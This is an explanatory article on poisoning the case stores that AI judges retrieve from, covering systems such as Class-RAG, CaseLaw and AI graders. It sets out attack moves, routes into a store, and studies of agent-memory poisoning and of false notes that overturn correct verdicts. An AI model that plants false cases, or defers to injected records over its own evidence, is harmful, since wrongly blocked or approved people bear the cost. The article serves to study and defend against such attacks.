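# Poisoning and manipulation of the case stores that AI judges retrieve from

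## How an AI judge uses a store of past cases

An AI judge is a model, or a system built around a model, that gives a verdict on a submission, such as whether to remove a post, what grade to give an exam answer or whether to approve a claim. Some AI judges look up similar past decisions before they answer. These decisions are kept as stored cases in a searchable collection called the case store. Each stored case holds the facts of an earlier submission, the recorded verdict and sometimes a rationale. An attacker who tampers with the store can therefore change the judge's verdicts without touching the model. This tampering is called poisoning, and a stored case inserted or altered for this purpose is a poisoned case.

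*Class-RAG* (Chen, Shen and colleagues, 2024) describes a Meta system that moderates the prompts people give to generative AI. In one example, the prompt under review describes a surgeon's steady hand guiding a scalpel through tissue. The search finds four earlier prompts, all about surgeons and sharp instruments. Two are marked "unsafe" because a description of surgery could encourage self-harm or upset people, and two are marked "safe" because they describe medical work neutrally. The recorded verdicts add information, since a reader could hardly guess them from the texts alone. For example, a "steady" hand got one verdict and a "confident" hand the other. The expected answer is "unsafe", with a citation to the unsafe case whose wording is closest.

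Now suppose someone changes that one record from "unsafe" to "safe" and rewrites its explanation to fit. Class-RAG keeps safe and unsafe cases in separate sub-libraries and fetches the two nearest from each. The altered case is now one of the two safe cases it fetches, and a less similar case replaces it among the unsafe ones. The model and the user's prompt are unchanged, but the closest case the judge reads, a near-copy of the prompt (a stored case with the same facts and a few details changed), is now labeled "safe". The judge may still answer "unsafe", since it also has its own training and two unsafe cases to draw on.

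### Finding similar cases

The search needs a measure of how alike two texts are. An embedding model turns each text into a list of numbers, its embedding, in such a way that texts of similar meaning lie close together. The usual measure of closeness is cosine similarity, which treats two embeddings as arrows from the same starting point and takes the cosine of the angle between them:

cos(a, b) = (a · b) / (|a| |b|)

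The top of the fraction is the sum of the products of matching entries in the two lists. The bottom is the product of the lengths of the two arrows. A result of 1 means the arrows point the same way, and 0 means they are at right angles. Top-k retrieval returns the k stored cases with the highest scores.

Real embeddings have hundreds or thousands of entries, but two are enough to show the arithmetic. Let the submission's embedding be (3, 4), an arrow of length 5, and let the store hold four cases.

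| Stored case | Embedding | Recorded verdict | Cosine similarity to (3, 4) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | (5, 12) | remove | 63/65 ≈ 0.97 |
| B | (4, 3) | remove | 24/25 = 0.96 |
| C | (12, 5) | keep | 56/65 ≈ 0.86 |
| D | (4, −3) | keep | 0 |

With k = 2, the search returns A and B, which both favour removal. An attacker then adds a case P with the embedding (6, 8) and the verdict "keep". Its score is 50/50 = 1, the highest possible, so the search now returns P and A. The judge receives one case on each side, and B is left out although it is still in the store. Because the search returns a fixed number of cases, a planted case with a false verdict also displaces a case with a true one.

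Some systems instead rank by straight-line distance (also called Euclidean or L2 distance). If every embedding has length 1, the two measures give the same order, because the squared distance equals 2 − 2 cos(a, b). Otherwise the orders can differ. In the example, B is the nearest case by distance, at about 1.4, while P is 5 away. Many embedding models produce embeddings of length 1, so the choice of measure often makes no difference.

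### When a model reads the cases

The "RAG" in Class-RAG stands for retrieval-augmented generation, the practice of looking up text and giving it to a language model along with the question. The system embeds the incoming prompt, fetches its four cases by L2 distance, and places their texts, labels and explanations above the prompt. A classifier that Chen and colleagues fine-tuned from Llama-3-8b, an open-weight model from Meta, reads all of this and outputs one token. The system uses the probability of the token "unsafe" as its score. During training the model also learned to cite a case and give its reasons after the verdict, but in use it stops at the first token to save time. A moderator can therefore see the four retrieved cases but gets no citation showing which one influenced the verdict.

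The even split between safe and unsafe cases both helps and limits anyone who plants records. A planted case labeled "safe" competes for a place only against other safe cases, so it has fewer rivals than it would in a single ranking. But it cannot push out the unsafe cases, so the judge always sees both kinds.

The main store in the experiments held 7,050 cases. To build it, Chen and colleagues grouped similar prompts from a public dataset into clusters and kept the prompt at the centre of each. A larger model, Llama-3-70b, wrote the explanations. At least one explanation was faulty even without an attacker. In another printed example, the explanation field of an unsafe case contains what looks like an error message, which the judge receives with the rest of the record.

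*Customize Multi-modal RAI Guardrails with Precedent-based predictions* (Yang, Tran and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that relies still more on machine-written records. The system, from the University of California, Los Angeles, and Amazon, checks images against policies that each customer can define. The customer supplies a few images with yes-or-no labels. For each image, a model writes a caption, predicts the label and gives a rationale. If the prediction matches the customer's label, the system adds the result to the store. If not, the model criticises its caption, rewrites it and tries again, without human involvement.

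For a new image, the system retrieves the single most relevant precedent and gives the judge that precedent's rationale and policy. With 16 labelled images per policy, this raised GPT-4o's F1 score to 0.726, from 0.584 with a prompt that listed every policy. F1 runs from 0 to 1 and combines precision, the share of flagged items that should have been flagged, with recall, the share of items that should have been flagged that the system did flag. Using a single precedent keeps the prompt short, but if that precedent is false, the prompt contains no other case that could contradict it.

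### When the recorded verdicts are votes

In *CaseLaw*, Lu, Li and colleagues (2026) describe a system in which no model makes the final decision. They work at Xiaohongshu, the company behind the social network RedNote, and tested the system on posts that set men and women against each other. The system rates each post as safe, low-risk, mid-risk or high-risk.

1. A model called NoteCap reduces the post to a fixed form: some six to eight suspicious passages copied word for word, a core claim, a topic, a subtopic and a type of expression.
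2. An embedding model turns that form into an embedding.
3. The search finds the 16 most similar cases, by cosine similarity, in a store of 40,000.
4. Each stored case has its own similarity threshold. A retrieved case counts only if its similarity to the post reaches that threshold.
5. Every case that passes counts as one vote for its recorded verdict, and the verdict with the most votes wins. Higher average similarity breaks a tie, and if no case passes, the post goes to a human.

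The threshold keeps loosely related cases out of the vote. Lu and colleagues set a separate threshold for each case by checking how different values affect the number of violations caught and safe posts wrongly flagged. A case with only veiled signs of hostility gets a high threshold, so it counts only when a post closely matches it. Among cases that pass their thresholds, a similarity of 0.99 counts no more than one of 0.80, except in a tie.

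Which parts of a record are worth attacking depends on whether a judge model reads the retrieved cases or the system only counts their votes. CaseLaw stores a rationale with each case, but only for auditors, and it has no effect on the vote. In Class-RAG the judge reads the explanation, so a persuasive false one might itself do harm. Voting also gives the operator repeatable results, with precision and recall identical to two decimal places over five runs. However, no model reads the retrieved cases when they are only counted as votes, so none has a chance to disregard an absurd one.

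*Case Law Grounding* (Chen and Zhang, 2025) describes a separate system, despite the similar name, that decides whether to keep or remove Reddit comments and also rates social media posts for toxicity. It retrieves the 15 nearest past cases by cosine similarity. A language model, GPT-4-turbo in the experiments, then reads the cases one at a time with their recorded verdicts and marks each as relevant or not, but it cannot give a verdict of its own. The system adopts the most common verdict among the relevant cases and uses the closest case's verdict to break ties.

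That filter offers limited protection against false records. The model's instructions define a relevant case as one that has some similarity to the new comment. A false record that closely resembles the comment easily meets that test, and the instructions don't tell the model to check whether the recorded verdict was right.

### Grades and disputes

*Language Models are Few-Shot Graders* (Zhao, Silva and Poulsen, 2025) describes a system that grades new answers by showing a model similar answers that an instructor has already graded. For each new answer, the system picks the five graded answers to the same question whose embeddings are nearest by Euclidean distance. The model receives those answers with their grades and returns a grade from 0 to 100 with feedback.

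Zhao and colleagues tested how much retrieval helps by comparing it with supplying five random graded answers or none. On answers from a data structures course, GPT-4o's root mean square error, which gives extra weight to large misses, was 20.6 points with no examples, 14.9 with random ones and 11.7 with similar ones. Most of the improvement came from having any graded examples, and choosing similar ones reduced the error by about three more points. But on a set of answers about computer networks, the reasoning model o1-preview did slightly worse with similar examples than with random ones, though that test used only 200 answers. *Ensemble ToT of LLMs and Its Application to Automatic Grading System* (Ito and Ma, 2025) describes another grader with the same structure, ASAS-F-RAG by Fateen and colleagues, which retrieves the three to five most similar past answers.

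Some online marketplaces let panels of 17 volunteer jurors settle disputes between buyers and sellers. *CyberJurors* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2026) simulates such a panel with 17 model-based jurors, who discuss a case for up to three rounds and then vote. For each past dispute, a language model reads the real jurors' votes and reasons and turns them into general guidelines. When a new dispute arrives, the system finds the most similar past dispute by cosine similarity and gives each simulated juror the three guidelines from it that best fit that juror's assigned persona.

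Adding these precedents raised accuracy from 70.2% to 72.5%, a much smaller gain than that from structured reasoning about the evidence and a set of written rules, which together had already raised it from 54.2% to 67.3%. Having 17 jurors gives less protection against manipulation than it might seem, because they all draw on the same retrieved precedent. A false guideline could also affect later ones even after someone deletes it, because the model sees the guidelines of similar older disputes when it writes those for a new dispute added to the base.

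The systems differ in what they keep and in how much of it can reach the verdict:

| System | What a stored case holds | What the search returns | What produces the verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Class-RAG (Chen and colleagues) | prompt, label, embedding, explanation | two nearest safe and two nearest unsafe cases | a model that reads them |
| Image guardrail (Yang and colleagues) | image, caption, label, rationale, policy | the most relevant case | a model that reads it |
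| CaseLaw (Lu and colleagues) | original content, structured form, embedding, label, rationale, threshold | 16 nearest cases | a count of votes |
| Case Law Grounding (Chen and Zhang) | comment or post, past decision or rating, embedding | 15 nearest cases | a count of votes, after a model drops cases it finds irrelevant |
| Short-answer grader (Zhao and colleagues) | answer, instructor's grade, embedding | five nearest answers | a model that reads them |
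| CyberJurors (Sun and colleagues) | dispute record, jurors' votes and reasons, embedding, guidelines | the most similar dispute and its guidelines | a majority of 17 simulated jurors |

### Why operators want a store they can edit

A moderation team that finds a new kind of harmful content wants to stop it the same day. If the rules are built into a trained model, the team has to collect and label examples, then retrain the model, which Chen and colleagues say takes several days to weeks. With Class-RAG, the team adds cases to the store, and the change takes effect within minutes to hours, depending on how fast the system rebuilds its search index.

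Adding cases to the store can greatly improve a judge's performance. On a set of prompts unlike those in its training data, Class-RAG had an area under the precision-recall curve of 0.229, where 1 is perfect. After Chen and colleagues added 1,691 cases to the store, without changing the model, it scored 0.791. The added cases came from the same datasets as the test prompts, so this result is close to the best the method can do. An operator facing a new kind of prompt will have fewer and less relevant examples to add.

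CaseLaw uses the same property to keep up with policy changes. Moderators search the store by similarity and by keyword for cases that a new rule might affect, then revise the recorded verdicts and rationales. The embeddings stay the same because the content of the posts has not changed. Lu and colleagues tested this with four new exemptions, including one for factual discussion of a single individual and one for legal education. The exemptions changed the correct label of 10,000 of the 50,000 posts in their dataset. After the change, average precision across the four risk levels fell from 84.6% to 82.9%, and average recall fell from 83.9% to 82.8%.

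Recall fell from 90.1% to 83.8% on high-risk posts but rose on mid-risk posts, changes that the averages don't show. Even so, the rival systems in the comparison declined far more. Precision fell from 77.2% to 65.1% for a fine-tuned model and from 79.5% to 66.0% for a version of Class-RAG. It is hard to tell how much of that gap comes from the voting design and how much from the relabelled cases.

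Operators also have a reason to keep adding cases. When Lu and colleagues enlarged the CaseLaw store from 1,000 cases to 40,000, average F1 rose from 64.0% to 83.8%. A store that grows out of everyday moderation will contain many cases that its owners have never looked at closely.

It is less clear whether past cases guide a judge better than written rules. Chen and Zhang found that GPT-4-turbo was 21 to 33 percentage points more accurate with precedents than with the communities' written guidelines in four of five groups, with no significant difference in the fifth. *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?* (Majumdar, Paul and colleagues, 2026) reported much weaker results for past cases, using newer models and posts from the social network Bluesky. On a random sample of posts, Gemini 3.5 reached an F1 of 0.59 with past decisions as examples and 0.60 with the full written policy.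 The examples made Gemma 4, an open-weight model, about 6.5 times slower because they added dozens of posts and their images to each query.

The examples that worked best for Majumdar and colleagues were typical of each violation. Retrieving the past violations most similar to the post under review worked less well, and models flagged too many posts, often as "rude". One likely reason is that the similar examples came only from posts that Bluesky had already moderated, while the safe examples came from a separate collection of organisations' accounts. A harmless post therefore appeared beside the violations most like it, without equally similar harmless posts. Class-RAG avoids this by retrieving both the nearest harmless cases and the nearest violating ones. Newer models may simply be better at applying a long written policy, in which case the main attraction of a case store is how easily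 people can change it.

### What an attacker can do

Editing the store requires no training run or new release, so it avoids any checks that come with them. A false record can affect verdicts as soon as the index includes it. The published evaluations of these judges provide little evidence of how often this would happen, because researchers did not tamper with the records, except in one experiment where Chen and colleagues reversed every label in Class-RAG's store. Chen and colleagues also tested Class-RAG against users who disguise a harmful prompt with typos or split words, but they left the store unaltered in those tests.

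An attacker has three moves: insert, alter and match. Inserting means adding a new case with a false verdict. Altering means changing the verdict of a stored case, or another field that affects the outcome, such as the explanation in Class-RAG or the threshold in CaseLaw. Matching means wording a submission or a planted case so that the search retrieves the planted case for that submission.

These moves aim for either wrongful approval or wrongful blocking. In wrongful approval, the judge passes a submission it should have stopped, so a fraudulent claim gets paid or a weak answer earns full marks. In wrongful blocking, it stops one it should have passed, such as a rival's honest post.

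## How far a retrieved case moves a verdict

A poisoned case helps an attacker only if the judge follows it after retrieving it. Yao, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Precedent Labels and Facts Shift LLM Approval Decisions in Opposite Directions*, measured how far AI judges follow past cases when approving or denying refund, warranty and insurance requests under written rules. The researchers chose the past cases themselves and did not attack a live store, but they changed the recorded verdicts and the facts separately, so their results show how each affects the judge's decision.

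The main experiment uses nine public policies, including Steam's refund rules, Best Buy's returns policy and the US tax authority's rules on penalty relief. One person paraphrased each policy into five or six numbered criteria and wrote 310 requests that looked hard to decide. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, the main model, then decided each request four times with no past cases to read. The 65 requests that it both approved and denied across the four runs became the submissions. These are close calls, so the effect on ordinary requests is probably smaller.

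For each request, the same person wrote six near-copies, changing one to five fields in each. The policy calls for approving three of them and denying the other three. The judge saw one of these sets of three at a time, with the recorded verdicts all "approve", all "deny" or missing. A condition with no past cases brought the total to seven, and DeepSeek decided every request six times in each. The request and the criteria were the same in every condition, and the instructions told the judge to apply the criteria to the request's own facts.

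A second set of 34 requests falls under the policies of six fictional retailers and insurers, so no model can have seen those policies in training. DeepSeek drafted the near-copies for these requests, and the near-copies always included a verdict in the main test. Two more models, GPT-5.6 Luna and Claude Haiku 5.5, also decided the fictional requests, and the whole public-policy experiment was repeated with Luna.

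### A refund request on Steam

One request comes from a customer who bought a co-op game nine days ago and has played it for three hours. An update has since removed the online co-op mode that the store page advertised. The policy guarantees a refund only within 14 days of purchase and under two hours of play, and sends other requests to discretionary review. Without past cases, DeepSeek approved this request in one of six tries.

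The search tool then returned three near-copies of the request, with the same complaint about the co-op mode but with facts that call for denial. One customer wants a refund for in-game currency, which the policy excludes. Another lost the right to a refund by being banned from the game for cheating. The third bought the game 200 days earlier and has played it for 120 hours. DeepSeek approved the request in none of six tries when these cases were recorded as "deny", and in all six when they were recorded as "approve". One of its stated reasons for approval relied on what had happened "in similar past cases". It approved none when the cases had no verdicts.

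Only three recorded verdicts differ between the none-of-six and six-of-six conditions. Two of the three false approvals contradict an explicit rule in the same prompt, so DeepSeek had enough information to reject in both instances.

### Separating the verdict from the facts

Yao and colleagues define two quantities. Write A(facts, verdict) for the share of decisions that approve the request when the retrieved cases have those facts and that recorded verdict. The label effect L is the change in approval when the recorded verdicts switch from "deny" to "approve", averaged over the two sets of facts:

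L = ½ { [A(approvable, "approve") − A(approvable, "deny")] + [A(deniable, "approve") − A(deniable, "deny")] }

The facts contrast F leaves the verdicts out and compares the two sets of facts:

F = A(approvable, none) − A(deniable, none)

DeepSeek's approval rates on the public policies supply the numbers. Each cell covers 390 decisions, and with no past cases the rate was 55.1%.

| Recorded verdict on all three cases | Facts that call for approval | Facts that call for denial |
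|---|---|---|
| "approve" | 44.1% | 73.6% |
| none | 33.1% | 59.2% |
| "deny" | 5.6% | 28.7% |

The label effect is 41.7 percentage points, the average of 44.1 − 5.6 = 38.5 and 73.6 − 28.7 = 44.9. The facts contrast is 33.1 − 59.2, or −26.2 points when calculated from unrounded figures. Surprisingly, past cases that deserved approval made the judge less likely to approve the request, even though the prompt did not include the decisions in those cases.

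The other models show the same pattern where Yao and colleagues tested them. The brackets give 95% intervals, in percentage points.

| Model | L, public policies | L, fictional policies | F, public policies |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | +41.7 [31.3, 52.0] | +53.7 [40.7, 66.7] | −26.2 [−40.0, −12.8] |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | +32.7 [22.2, 41.9] | +31.2 [18.4, 44.6] | −21.0 [−35.4, −9.5] |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | no test | +30.9 [16.9, 45.7] | no test |

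The label effect was positive in all nine public policies for both DeepSeek and Luna. The facts contrast has wide intervals, so its size is less certain, but it was negative in all nine policies for DeepSeek.

An attacker who plants a strong, properly approved claim to help a weak one through may instead lower the weak claim's chance of approval. In the table of approval rates, three past cases that deserved approval and received it left the request with a 44.1% chance, lower than with no past cases at all. The highest approval rate, 73.6%, came from cases that deserved denial but carried the verdict "approve", and the lowest, 5.6%, came from cases that deserved approval but carried "deny". The most effective records were therefore those whose verdicts contradicted their facts. A defender can check for this contradiction, and Yao and colleagues had partial success with a second model that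 decides each stored case again from its facts.

The same table suggests that wrongful blocking is easier to cause than wrongful approval. Adding the word "deny" to the same facts lowered approval by 27.5 and 30.5 points, while adding "approve" raised it by 11.0 and 14.4. These figures are simple subtractions of one model's averages, but a similar asymmetry appears in *AMEL* (Temkit, 2026), where twelve models judged code, forum comments and meals after a run of earlier verdicts in the same conversation. A run of mostly "no" verdicts shifted the next verdict about one and a half times as much as a run of mostly "yes" verdicts.

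All three retrieved cases carried the same verdict in these tests, so the numbers describe an attacker who controls every case the judge reads. Chen and colleagues' test, which reversed every label in Class-RAG's store, has the same limit. One false case among honest ones could have much less effect, and the effect may not grow in proportion to the number of false cases. Liu (2026), in *In-Context Fixation*, gave small language models eight labelled examples in simple sorting tasks, such as telling descriptions of dogs from descriptions of cats. Qwen3-8B got 42% of the test items right when seven of the eight examples had the misleading label, and none right when all eight did. These were base models, with no training to follow instructions, and the effect was weaker in at least one chat model. The results are too weak a basis for inferring a threshold for judges, but they are a reason not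 to assume that one false case in three has a third of the effect of three.

### Why strong past cases make a request look weaker

Yao and colleagues consider two explanations for the facts contrast. One is that the judge learns from the approvable cases what the request lacks, which they call discriminative inference. The approvable near-copies of the Steam request differ from it only in playtime, which runs from 40 minutes to an hour and a half. Next to them, the customer's three hours stand out. (This particular request could not show a drop, since DeepSeek almost never approved it anyway.)

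The other explanation is a contrast bias, in which strong cases raise the standard for whatever the judge sees next. In *AI Can Be Cognitively Biased*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2024) found a similar effect in judges of search results, where GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and a Llama 2 model gave documents lower relevance scores after a batch of highly relevant ones.

The drop also occurs on requests that people think should be approved, where it moves the judge away from the right answer. Three people judged 40 of the 65 requests from the policy and the facts alone, then agreed on an answer for each. The facts contrast was −24.6 points [−40.4, −10.5] on the requests they would approve and −23.3 points [−43.3, −4.2] on those they would deny. If the judge were only noticing real defects, the drop should fall mainly on requests that deserve denial. With only 19 and 20 requests in the two groups, the comparison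 could have missed a fairly large difference between them.

This result rules out the most reassuring interpretation, that the judge is only correcting itself, but it is consistent with both discriminative inference and contrast bias, because a judge can notice a real difference and still give it more weight than the rules do. A better test would use past cases that qualify under an unrelated rule and so don't show what the request lacks. Such cases should cause a drop under contrast bias but not under discriminative inference. Until someone runs that test, it is hard to predict how the facts of a planted case will affect a particular submission.

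Most of the change in approval comes from the approvable cases. Yao and colleagues compared each set of cases, shown without verdicts, with a search that returned nothing. The approvable cases lowered approval by 22.3 points [−32.2, −12.9]. The deniable cases raised it by 6.7 points, but the interval [−2.2, 15.2] includes zero. The drop is also less certain when the model decided the approvable cases earlier in the same conversation. DeepSeek approved the next request 9.4 points less often after deciding three clearly approvable cases than after deciding three clearly deniable ones, but that interval [−26.8, 5.4] also includes zero.

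### Where the effect holds and where it fades

Where the cases appeared in the conversation made little difference. On the fictional policies, DeepSeek's label effect was 43.4 points when the cases were in a user's message, 46.3 when they were in one of the model's own earlier messages, and 40.8 when a search tool returned them. An operator therefore gains little by moving the same cases elsewhere.

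Letting the model think before it answers reduced the effect but left most of it. In a paired run on the fictional policies, the label effect was 37.5 points [25.8, 50.0] with thinking and 55.1 points [43.2, 66.2] without. Thinking also lowered DeepSeek's approval rate when it saw no past cases, from 54.4% to 25.0%, and some of the reduction in the label effect may reflect that lower starting point.

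The evidence is weaker for requests that are not close calls. Yao and colleagues tested DeepSeek on 72 requests from outside the selected group, mostly ones it had always approved or always denied. With each request, they showed it past cases that were near-copies of a different request under the same policy. Switching the verdicts on those cases moved approval by 4.0 points [0.3, 7.8], which narrowly missed the standard the team had set in advance. For requests that DeepSeek always denied without past cases, the estimate was −0.3 points [−3.6, 2.7].

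This test doesn't show that clear requests are safe, because it used only near-copies of a different request, which have a much smaller label effect even on close calls. Nobody has shown DeepSeek a clear-cut request beside false near-copies of that same request, which a determined attacker would want to arrange. Luna's results are a reason for caution. Without past cases, Luna gave the same answer in all six tries on 45 of the 65 public-policy requests, so these were hardly close calls for it. Near-copies of those 45 requests still produced a label effect of 27.2 points [17.4, 37.0], compared with 45.0 on the other 20.

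Temkit's experiment supports the link between a model's uncertainty and the influence of earlier verdicts. Those verdicts shifted the model's answers by about five percentage points on average. By a standardised measure, the effect was roughly twice as strong on items where the model's answers varied as on items where it always gave the same answer. The effect was weakest in content moderation, where the statistical evidence for it was also weakest.

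Yao and colleagues also tried 24 requests that required one step of arithmetic, such as counting days against a 14-day limit. DeepSeek got 79.9% right without any cases, 93.8% with three correctly recorded cases and 81.2% when the verdicts in those cases were reversed. The 12.5-point gap between correct and reversed verdicts is inconclusive, with an interval from −1.5 to 31.9. On these estimates, reversing the verdicts removed almost all the benefit of the cases but did not make DeepSeek less accurate than it was without them.

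### Earlier scores and reviews

No comparable experiment tests the effect of grades separately from that of answers in a store of marked work. The nearest evidence on grading concerns an earlier score for the same piece of work. In *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems*, Kapetanovic, Altwlkany and colleagues (2026) asked eight models to score 20 fixed texts from 0 to 5, where 4 or more counts as acceptance. The texts were summaries, code reviews, creative writing and factual answers, five of each.

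Each text came with no history, with a note that it was a revision, or with that note plus an attempt number and a prior score. The researchers drew the prior score at random from below 4, so it carried no information about the text. They ran every combination 100 times at each of four randomness settings, for a total of 192,000 attempted calls.

The full set of details lowered the average score in seven of the eight models compared with no history. Claude 4.5 Sonnet dropped by 0.71 points [0.25, 1.14] and GPT-4.1 by 0.41 [0.36, 0.46], while Llama-3.1-8B barely changed. Drops of this size matter near a pass mark, and acceptance fell by 22.3 percentage points for Claude and 14.4 for GPT-4.1. Every prior score was a failing one, so the experiment doesn't show whether a false high score would raise a weak answer's score. It also doesn't isolate the effect of the prior score, because the attempt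 count appeared along with it.

It is also unclear how much the exact prior score matters. On one piece of creative writing, GPT-4.1 gave lower scores whenever the details were present, by almost the same amount whether the prior score was 1.0 or 3.9. But on one summary, its score rose by about 0.27 points for each extra point of prior score. If the first pattern is common, an attacker who wants to lower a grade gains little from choosing an extreme prior score.

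Kapetanovic and colleagues then tested GPT-4.1 on real data from a system that checks messaging campaigns for compliance, a task closer to moderation. When they gave GPT-4.1 a false earlier label for each of 219 messages that the original classifier had labelled correctly, its accuracy fell from 76.3% to 68.5%. It switched to the false label on 17 of the 167 messages it had judged correctly without the label. In a separate group of 222 messages that the classifier had mislabelled, GPT-4.1 corrected 21.6% when it didn't see the classifier's label and 11.3% when it did.

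A warning to ignore earlier reviews removed the drop in accuracy on the compliance data. A similar warning did not help on the one summary where it was tried. The score fell by 0.46 points with the warning and 0.43 without it. Asking for step-by-step analysis increased the fall to 0.63 points.

Judges that can check the evidence themselves are also vulnerable. In *Grounded but Not Immune*, Brown, Pahwa and colleagues (2026) studied four judges that could run code, query databases and inspect files to decide whether another AI agent had finished its task. A single false note saying that a domain expert had already reviewed the work overturned up to 40% of a judge's correct verdicts. In most of these reversals by the two Claude judges, the judge investigated, stated the right conclusion and then sided with the note. On four of the five datasets, a false report of failure overturned more correct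 verdicts than a false report of success, which is consistent with the stronger effect of "deny" in Yao and colleagues' table.

These earlier scores and notes are all about the item under review, whereas a stored case is about a different item. A judge has some reason to treat a review of the same item as evidence, so retrieved cases may not move verdicts by the same amount. A stored case that nearly copies the submission is the most like a review of the same item, because its facts are almost the same.

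### Why older studies seemed to disagree

Before anyone ran these tests on judges, researchers had argued for several years about whether the labels on examples in a prompt matter. Min, Lyu and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations*, gave models 16 examples of a task and replaced the correct labels with random ones. Across 26 datasets and 12 combinations of model and method, performance usually fell by no more than five points. The examples seemed to help mainly by showing what the inputs look like and which answers are possible. If the same were true of case stores, false verdicts in them would do little harm.

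A year later, Jerry Wei and colleagues (2023) reported what looked like the opposite in *Larger language models do in-context learning differently*. They reversed the labels in the prompt, marking every positive review as negative and every negative review as positive. The accuracy of OpenAI's text-davinci-002 fell from 90.3% to 22.5%, far below the 50% that guessing would give. The model had largely adopted the reversed rule, while small models did not.

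Studies disagree partly because some used random labels and others used reversed ones. With two possible answers, about half of all random labels are still correct, and the wrong ones form no pattern that a model could learn, whereas reversed labels follow a consistent false rule. *What In-Context Learning "Learns" In-Context* (Pan, Gao and colleagues, 2023) separated recognising a familiar task from learning a new pairing of inputs and labels, and found that only the second ability improves as models grow. Wei and colleagues found that models tuned to follow instructions were less likely to adopt reversed labels. The effect also varies between datasets in ways that averages hide. *Ground-Truth Labels Matter* (Yoo and colleagues, 2022) found a gap of about 80 points between correct and entirely wrong labels on one hate-speech dataset.

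The most important difference for a case store is that Min and colleagues drew their examples at random, whereas a judge's search returns the most similar cases. *Z-ICL* (Lyu, Min and colleagues, 2022) compared the two approaches with the open model GPT-J. Random labels did little harm on randomly drawn examples but much more on the nearest ones. When one example was identical to the test item and had the wrong label, GPT-J repeated that label 74% of the time, and the larger GPT-NeoX did so 82% of the time. The reassuring result from Min and colleagues is therefore weak evidence about a system that retrieves near-copies by design.

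Larger models resist this copying better when they know the task. In *Unveiling In-Context Learning*, Zhao, Fu and colleagues (2024) put a wrongly labelled copy of the test item in the prompts of models with up to 40 billion parameters. On tasks the models recognised, smaller models tended to repeat the wrong label, while larger ones tended to rely on what they already knew. On tasks they did not recognise, models copied the labels of similar examples, and larger models did so more. A judge facing a close call under a discretionary clause has little knowledge of its own to rely on, even if it understands the task well. That may be why the recorded verdicts had such a large effect on Yao and colleagues' much newer models.

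## How an attacker's case gets into the store

In the refund experiments, Yao and colleagues chose the past cases and showed them to the judge directly. A real attacker first needs a write path, which is any way to add or change records in the store. Most measurements of these attacks come from AI agents, which are models that carry out tasks with tools and keep a memory of earlier sessions. The measurements show what an attacker can get stored and retrieved, but an agent's memory differs from a judge's case store in ways that affect how far the results apply to judges.

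### Direct access

A moderator, a data engineer or someone with a stolen staff password can write directly to the store. This attacker needs no clever wording, because the search returns whatever the database holds. They can change any field, including the facts, the recorded verdict, the rationale and, in CaseLaw, the similarity threshold. Even changing many verdicts at once might not stand out in CaseLaw, because its moderators also do this when the rules change. The obstacles are ordinary office security: logins, approval by a second person and a log of changes.

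Research on agents tends to set aside attackers who can write to the store directly. AgentPoison, an early attack on agent memory, assumed that the attacker had this access. Dong, Xu and colleagues (2025) criticised that assumption as unrealistic in *Memory Injection Attacks on LLM Agents via Query-Only Interaction*. Their criticism is fair for a personal assistant, whose memory few people can reach, but weaker for a moderation or claims team, where many people add and correct cases as part of their jobs.

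### Cases from customers and partners

Some operators let outsiders supply decided cases. In the image guardrail from the University of California, Los Angeles, and Amazon, the labels come from customers, so an attacker would need only a customer's account. When the model's prediction disagrees with a customer's label, the model rewrites its caption to support that label, even if the label is false.

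A false case harms only one customer as long as the operator keeps each customer's cases separate. If several insurers pooled their decided claims, a false case from one could affect verdicts at all the others. The insurer that contributed the case would control its facts, verdict and perhaps its rationale, but the operator would still compute the embedding.

*When Agents Remember Too Much* (Torres, Shrestha and Misra, 2026) separates employees, contractors, vendors and other business partners from complete outsiders, because people with a working relationship know the names and projects that make a false message convincing. Both groups attack by sending emails with hidden instructions to an AI personal assistant. Across five agent designs, the false content reached memory about 98% of the time and later had its intended effect about 60% of the time. A partner who knows how a claims team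 words its files could similarly write a false case that looks routine.

### Imported datasets

An operator who starts without cases may copy them from elsewhere. *Benchmarking System One Models in Online Moderation* (2026) takes its precedents from existing research datasets, including two collections of offensive and hateful posts, and gives the model the five nearest posts and their recorded decisions. To poison such a store, an attacker would have to get false entries into the dataset before the operator copies it, or persuade the operator to use an altered copy. The operator can check a sample, but usually can't question the people who made the original decisions.

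The operator can limit the damage through how it selects cases. For Reddit posts, the benchmark draws precedents only from the same community, so a false case could not affect other communities. Class-RAG kept only the prompt at the centre of each cluster in a public dataset, which would have discarded most planted entries by chance. A model then wrote the explanations, so an attacker could have set an entry's text and label but not its explanation.

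The closest experiment to a bulk import targeted agent memory. In *MemoryGraft*, Srivastava and He (2025) attacked DataInterpreter, a data-analysis agent that saves its successful tasks and looks them up when a similar task arrives. The attacker supplied a document that looked like project notes. The agent ran the code in it, which built a memory of 110 past "successes". Ten were false and recommended unsafe shortcuts, such as skipping data checks.

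The agent then received 12 ordinary requests and retrieved 48 records. Of these, 23 (47.9%) were false, although false records made up only 9.1% of the memory. The attacker had phrased the false records to resemble common requests. The agent also combined the top three results of a keyword search with the top three of an embedding search, so a record needed to rank highly in only one of them.

The result is striking, but the experiment was limited. Srivastava and He wrote both the records and the test requests, and they counted retrievals without measuring how often the agent then took an unsafe shortcut. Because the 100 sound records also came from the attacker's document, the experiment is closer to an operator adopting a stranger's ready-made case store than to a few bad cases entering an established one.

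### Appeals and feedback

Appeals exist to correct mistakes, so it is natural to store the outcomes of successful ones. An attacker can appeal a case of their own with false evidence good enough to win. The check is the person who hears the appeal, and if the attacker fools that person, the store receives a wrong decision recorded in good faith, with a staff member's name and reasons.

*MemForm* (2026), a benchmark for agent memory, draws the same distinction. In content poisoning, the attacker controls what the system writes to memory, and so needs access to the point where it writes. Evidence poisoning requires only influence over the experiences from which the system forms the memory. The benchmark also covers scope poisoning, where a one-sided set of experiences leads the agent to learn a rule that is too broad. Appeals could also allow scope poisoning. A group that appealed only the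 removals it was likely to overturn would fill the store with correct reversals of one kind.

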